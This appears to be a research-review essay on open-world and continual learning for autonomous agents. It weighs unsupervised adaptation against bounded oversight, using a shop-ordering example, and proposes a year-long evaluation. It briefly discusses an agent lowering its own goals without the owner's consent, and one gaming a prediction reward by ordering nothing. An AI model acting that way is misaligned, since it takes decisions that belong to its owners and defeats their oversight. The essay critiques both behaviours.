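Multiplying the rows' success rates gives the chance that all the abilities work together only if they are independent. If eight independent abilities each worked 90% of the time, all eight would work together for only 43% of changes. This figure is too low for some agents, because the same skill helps with several steps. GPT-5.5, for instance, revised its strategy in nearly all the runs in which it recognised a problem. The figure is too high if one event disables several abilities, as when the owner's illness stopped the payment card, the review and the fallback together. Only a test of the whole agent can show which effect is larger.

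### What the proposals have in common

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) poses the problem of how an agent can recover from a sudden, unannounced change. The agent has to work out when the change happened and what revised knowledge would restore its performance. Holder and colleagues later used this problem to define open-world AI. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that leaves familiar coastal water and meets kelp that fouls its propellers, currents that drag it off course and a volcanic vent that degrades its batteries.

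Langley lists four parts that such an agent needs. A performance element does the ordinary work, and a monitoring element compares what happens with what the agent expected. A diagnostic element proposes causes for any mismatch and chooses among them, and a repair element changes only the knowledge that was at fault. Relearning everything would be too slow, and the next change might arrive before the agent finished.

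He also sorts environmental changes by what they alter.

| What changes | Example from Langley's vehicles | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The setting in space and time | A current reverses direction | The shop moves to larger premises |
| Structures, meaning things and their categories | Unfamiliar kelp appears | The supplier starts selling refills |
| Processes | A new chemical reaction drains the batteries | Deliveries take three days instead of one |
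| Constraints | The rules of a race change | A law bans a sweetener |

The supplier's closure removes a structure along with the deliveries that depended on it, so one event can belong in more than one row. The classification is still useful because it leads to hypotheses, though Langley offers no results for them. He suggests that agents will recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. He also suggests that a change affecting everything will do more damage than a local one but take less time to recover from, because it produces more evidence. In the shop, a 10% rise in every price appears on the first invoice. If only the price of candles rises, the shop may not find out for two months, because that is how often it buys them.

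*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) adds steps before and after learning. Its example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When the robot encounters something new, it first decides whether the novelty is relevant to its task, which a new chair is not. It then characterises what it sees: a person with luggage is probably a guest, and an animal is something for the staff to handle. Its response depends on that description. If the robot can't describe what it sees, it takes a low-risk default action, such as doing nothing. If it has found a guest, it asks for a name, takes pictures and learns to recognise that person, without an engineer starting the process. It assesses the risk of each decision.

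Liu and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses is often small, which makes the problem more manageable. A car can slow down, stop or swerve, so it only needs to learn enough about an unfamiliar object to choose among these. Similarly, the shop agent doesn't need to know exactly why the supplier vanished if every plausible cause calls for a trial order elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also describe a working chatbot that learns during conversation to match new wordings of a command to the right function of a program. The demonstration is useful, but a misunderstood command usually does much less harm than a wrong turn by a car.

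The most detailed list is the most recent. Meinert and colleagues set out ten properties, which they call desiderata, for an agent that keeps learning throughout one continuous life. In plainer words, the agent:

1. learns as it works, without resets and without labels that announce a new task
2. keeps useful abilities and can still acquire others
3. stays within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation
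4. spends little computation on easy problems and more on hard ones
5. controls what it observes, for instance by requesting a shelf count when it is unsure
6. remembers for as long as necessary, and connects a result to an action taken long before
7. learns things before they bring any reward, such as which other suppliers deliver locally
8. keeps revising a model that predicts what its actions will lead to
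9. weighs delays, competing aims and rare disasters
10. runs several plans at once, such as keeping milk in stock while it looks for a supplier.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent has shown all ten properties together. Langley similarly complained in 2019 that researchers had studied each of the abilities he listed separately but had not combined them. Their agreement, seven years apart, is some evidence but not strong evidence. Meinert and colleagues describe their list as opinionated and their review as selective, and five of the nine authors work at the same company, FractalBrain. They also consider the properties desirable, not strictly necessary, so an agent might run a shop for a year with only some of them.

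DARPA's SAIL-ON programme is the best test so far of the sequence of detection, diagnosis and repair that Langley and Liu describe. In 2019 its organisers planned nine types of novelty: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Holder and colleagues report that some agents did well without adapting at all, which is evidence against treating the three stages as ones every agent must complete. An owner with accounts at two suppliers can order from the second if the first one's lorry doesn't arrive, and so has less need of an agent that can diagnose the problem.

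### Where they disagree

The proposals differ in how much help they allow. Liu and colleagues rule out help from engineers but rely on guests, hotel staff and passengers for correct answers. In one of their examples, a self-driving car sees a black patch on the road and asks its passenger what it is. The passenger answers that it is tar, and the car then asks what to do. Liu and colleagues describe such training data as free. The developer doesn't pay for it, but the car needs the passenger's attention, and the passenger may be asleep or mistaken. Answering a question is much less of a burden for a shop owner than making a repair, but an agent that asks forty questions a night is not running unsupervised.

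They also disagree about how much a designer should build in. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that an agent can learn from few examples only if something limits the explanations it considers. He would give it separate forms of knowledge for categories, places, skills and natural processes. An agent that already distinguishes suppliers from products can attribute a missing delivery to the supplier after a few observations, because it has far fewer explanations to rule out. But the designer's categories are assumptions too, and a change that fits none of them will be harder to learn.

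*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) favours having a process like evolution supply the starting structure instead. It argues that engineers now do much of a system's learning for it by choosing the data, deciding when to train and checking the results. Its blueprint moves these jobs inside the system. System A learns by observing and System B learns by acting. System M, a controller, switches between them in response to internal signals such as uncertainty or prediction error. In the shop, System A would learn demand from the till and System B would learn by trying orders. After two missed deliveries, System M might suspend routine ordering and start a trial with another supplier.

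System M itself stays fixed during the agent's life. A separate process sets it beforehand by running many simulated lives and keeping the settings that do best. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that each whole life then counts as one data point, and that millions may be needed. If simulating one evening in the shop took a minute, a 300-evening life would take five hours, and running a million lives on 10,000 copies of the simulator would take about three weeks. That is feasible for a shop, but the simulator would contain only the kinds of change that its designers had included. Dupoux and colleagues offer the architecture as a sketch. In their judgement, fully autonomous learning of broad scope, which is much more ambitious than ordering stock for a shop, is probably decades away.

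Lehman and colleagues question whether to rely on a single agent. In the usual method, which they call *anticipate-and-train*, designers collect problems, add others they can foresee, train one policy and release it. Their alternative, *diversify-and-filter*, keeps many different strategies in use, discards those that fail when something unexpected happens, and keeps generating new ones. They think evolution, markets and science work largely this way. With this method, designers don't have to predict the supplier's closure, as long as some of the strategies happen to work after it.

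Whether profit is a good filter for strategies depends on how much damage a rare failure does. Suppose a chain has 20 shops, and ten of them use a second supplier at a cost of £3 an evening in lost discounts. If a supplier closes, a shop with no second supplier loses £1,000 while it finds another. With one closure every 1,500 evenings, the second supplier costs £4,500 for each £1,000 it saves. A chain that kept only the most profitable strategy would drop the second supplier, probably before any closure had happened, and on these figures it would be right. If a closure would bankrupt a shop, the second supplier is worth having, but the chain may learn this only by losing the ten shops without one. The owner of a single shop can only test the other strategies on paper, which won't show whether a new supplier delivers on time.

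In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be *antifragile*, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does. A shop agent would be antifragile if it dealt with its third supplier closure faster than its first, perhaps because it had started keeping a list of alternatives. A single recovery cannot show improvement, so a test has to include the same kind of trouble more than once.

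### When the goal no longer fits

Suppose a normal week's goods used to cost £2,000, exactly the budget, but cost £2,300 at the new supplier's prices. The agent can overspend by £300, buy 13% less or switch to cheaper brands. The owner asked for full shelves within the budget and never said which mattered more, because the two had never conflicted. With better learning, the agent would know what each option costs and might even predict which one the owner would choose, but it still wouldn't have the owner's permission to act on that prediction.

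Langley thinks a complete theory should let agents change their own motives. He gives the example of an Olympic runner who injures a knee and comes to value golf, or coaching younger athletes. Likewise, an agent that can no longer reach its old standard might lower its aspirations. He recognises that an agent that sets its own criteria is hard to evaluate, since it could assign a high value to everything. He suggests allowing only gradual changes as one safeguard, but this would not protect the shop for long. An agent that lowered its standard for a full shelf by 1% a week would be at 59% of the original standard after a year.

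The comparison with the runner is also incomplete, because the agent's goal belongs to the shop's owner. A runner can revise their own goal without anyone's consent, but an employee who decided that half-empty shelves were good enough would be making a decision that belonged to the owner.

The technical methods that Meinert and colleagues review help with part of this, because they can follow new preferences over several objectives once a person has supplied them. But the same review cites a proof that a single reward signal of the usual kind cannot represent most tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk, so the problem can start with the first statement of the goal, before anything changes. Dupoux and colleagues warn that internal signals can also come to conflict with what people wanted. For instance, an agent rewarded for predicting its stock accurately could do very well by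 ordering nothing, since an empty shelf is easy to predict.

The agent also needs to know whose instructions count. If the owner replies from abroad that the shop should sell the last 60 cans, the agent should refuse, because the law takes priority over the owner's instructions. Till records don't show who has authority over what, so someone has to tell the agent.

In a workable division, the agent could revise its beliefs and plans freely but only propose changes to its goal. Until the owner answers, it should choose the option that is easiest to reverse, such as buying a little less for two days. It should ask only when the options differ greatly in cost or one of them can't be undone, because an owner who gets ten questions a night will stop reading them. The owner can settle some conflicts beforehand, for instance by writing that sweets are the first thing to cut, but only the conflicts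 they think of.

### The case for keeping systems bounded

An owner may reasonably decide that none of this is worth the trouble. Bounded tasks, expiring permissions and regular reviews do not require the agent to recognise its own mistakes. A card that expires after 28 days stops working whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. People also keep control of the goal, because they reconsider it whenever they renew the permission.

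The agent may keep most of its value under these limits. Suppose it saves the owner 40 minutes an evening, or 280 minutes a week. A weekly review takes 30 minutes and renewing the card takes five minutes every four weeks, so the owner keeps about 89% of the saving. Dropping the reviews and renewals would save only another 27 hours a year.

Skipping reviews could be expensive. As an invented example, suppose one hidden fault begins at a random time in the year and costs £20 an evening until someone finds it. If weekly reviews always find the fault, it lasts three or four evenings on average and costs about £70. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding it, the expected cost rises to £210. With no review until the end of the year, the fault lasts six months on average and costs about £3,650. Compared with reviews that always find the fault, skipping them makes sense only if the owner's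 time is worth more than £130 an hour. The same pattern should hold wherever reviews are cheap and hidden faults are costly.

Bounded systems also have drawbacks. A permission can expire when it is most needed, and a busy owner may renew it without checking. Reviewers also catch only the problems they can recognize, so an owner who doesn't know about the new law will approve an order for more of the banned drink.

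The more serious objection is that people can't keep pace with some systems. A system might decide a thousand times a minute whether to block traffic on a computer network. A person who checks one decision every ten seconds would see six of the thousand. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the person would need about 100 checks, or 17 minutes, to find the first mistake. The system would make about 170 mistakes in that time. Other systems are out of people's physical reach. Langley's underwater vehicle can't wait for advice when kelp is caught in its propellers, and Domberg and Schildbach's rover on another planet has to adapt because no mechanic will come.

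Operators can often address this with a different kind of limit. The network system's blocks could expire after an hour unless a person confirmed them, so each mistake would be temporary. The underwater vehicle could surface every 12 hours to report. Such measures don't work for harm that is both immediate and permanent, or for a rover that needs to move before a signal can reach it. The case for an agent that adapts by itself is strongest in those situations, but they also give researchers the fewest chances to learn from failures.

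On present evidence, the bounded design is better for a shop, and probably for most office work. Dupoux and colleagues want systems to learn more freely, but they accept that freer exploration makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it, so even their design keeps some of the bounds.

### A test that would count as evidence

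A convincing test would need to put all the abilities under pressure in one agent. For the shop, it could work as follows.

- The agent runs one shop for 12 months without a restart. Debts, notes, spoiled stock and suppliers' opinions of the shop all carry over, and nobody alters the model, the harness or the instructions.
- A separate team invents the changes and introduces them at random times, without telling the agent or its developers.
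- The agent has fixed limits on money, computation and storage for the whole year.
- Everyone who helps records how many minutes it took and whether they gave information, gave approval or repaired something.
- The agent loses points for every irreversible harm, such as selling a banned product or losing an account for good.

The changes should cover all four of Langley's classes. Two should happen in the same week, and at least one should leave no trace in the sales data. An old condition should return, such as the first supplier reopening, to show whether the agent has kept what it knew. Another change should make parts of the goal conflict, so that the right response is to ask. There should also be long periods without changes, to show whether the agent keeps raising false alarms, which would make it a nuisance.

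Langley proposes plotting performance over time and marking each change, which shows performance falling and then recovering. Because the changes come at random times, averaging curves from different runs would blur these falls and recoveries, so he suggests separately measuring how long the agent takes to detect a change and how quickly it improves afterwards. Irreversible harm needs its own line in the results as well as a penalty, because a good year's profit could otherwise hide it. Similarly, Meinert and colleagues consider an explicit constraint more suitable in training than an arbitrary finite penalty when an outcome is unacceptable whenever it happens.

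They have proposed a test, a grid game in which an agent eats coloured beans to stay fed and hydrated. A salty bean immediately adds ten points of satiety but removes ten points of hydration ten steps later, so the agent should have a hydrating bean ready before eating it. The game never resets, and the agent is never told when something changes. It tests memory and preparation well, but each kind of bean always has the same effect, so it doesn't test whether an agent can revise outdated knowledge, as a shop agent would need to do if its supplier closed. They have not yet used the game to compare agents.

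One year in one shop would prove little. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 20 ends in irreversible harm, researchers would need 59 independent runs without such harm. Simulation makes that many runs practical, and trials in a few real shops could show whether the simulated changes were realistic. Developers would also have to disclose how they trained the agent. Meinert and colleagues expect that a large enough language-model agent could solve their game without learning much during it, and such a success would be weak evidence of continual learning. That would matter less to a shop owner, provided the agent could also handle changes that its training had not covered.

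The results would need to be compared with those of a simple program that counts the bags and reorders the shortfall, in case the year's changes are easy to handle. They would also need to be compared with those of the same agent with weekly reviews and a card that expires. If the unsupervised agent earned as much as the reviewed one, caused no more irreversible harm and took up less of people's time, the case for bounds in a shop would be much weaker. If it needed more than 27 hours of help over the year, the reviews would have taken less time.
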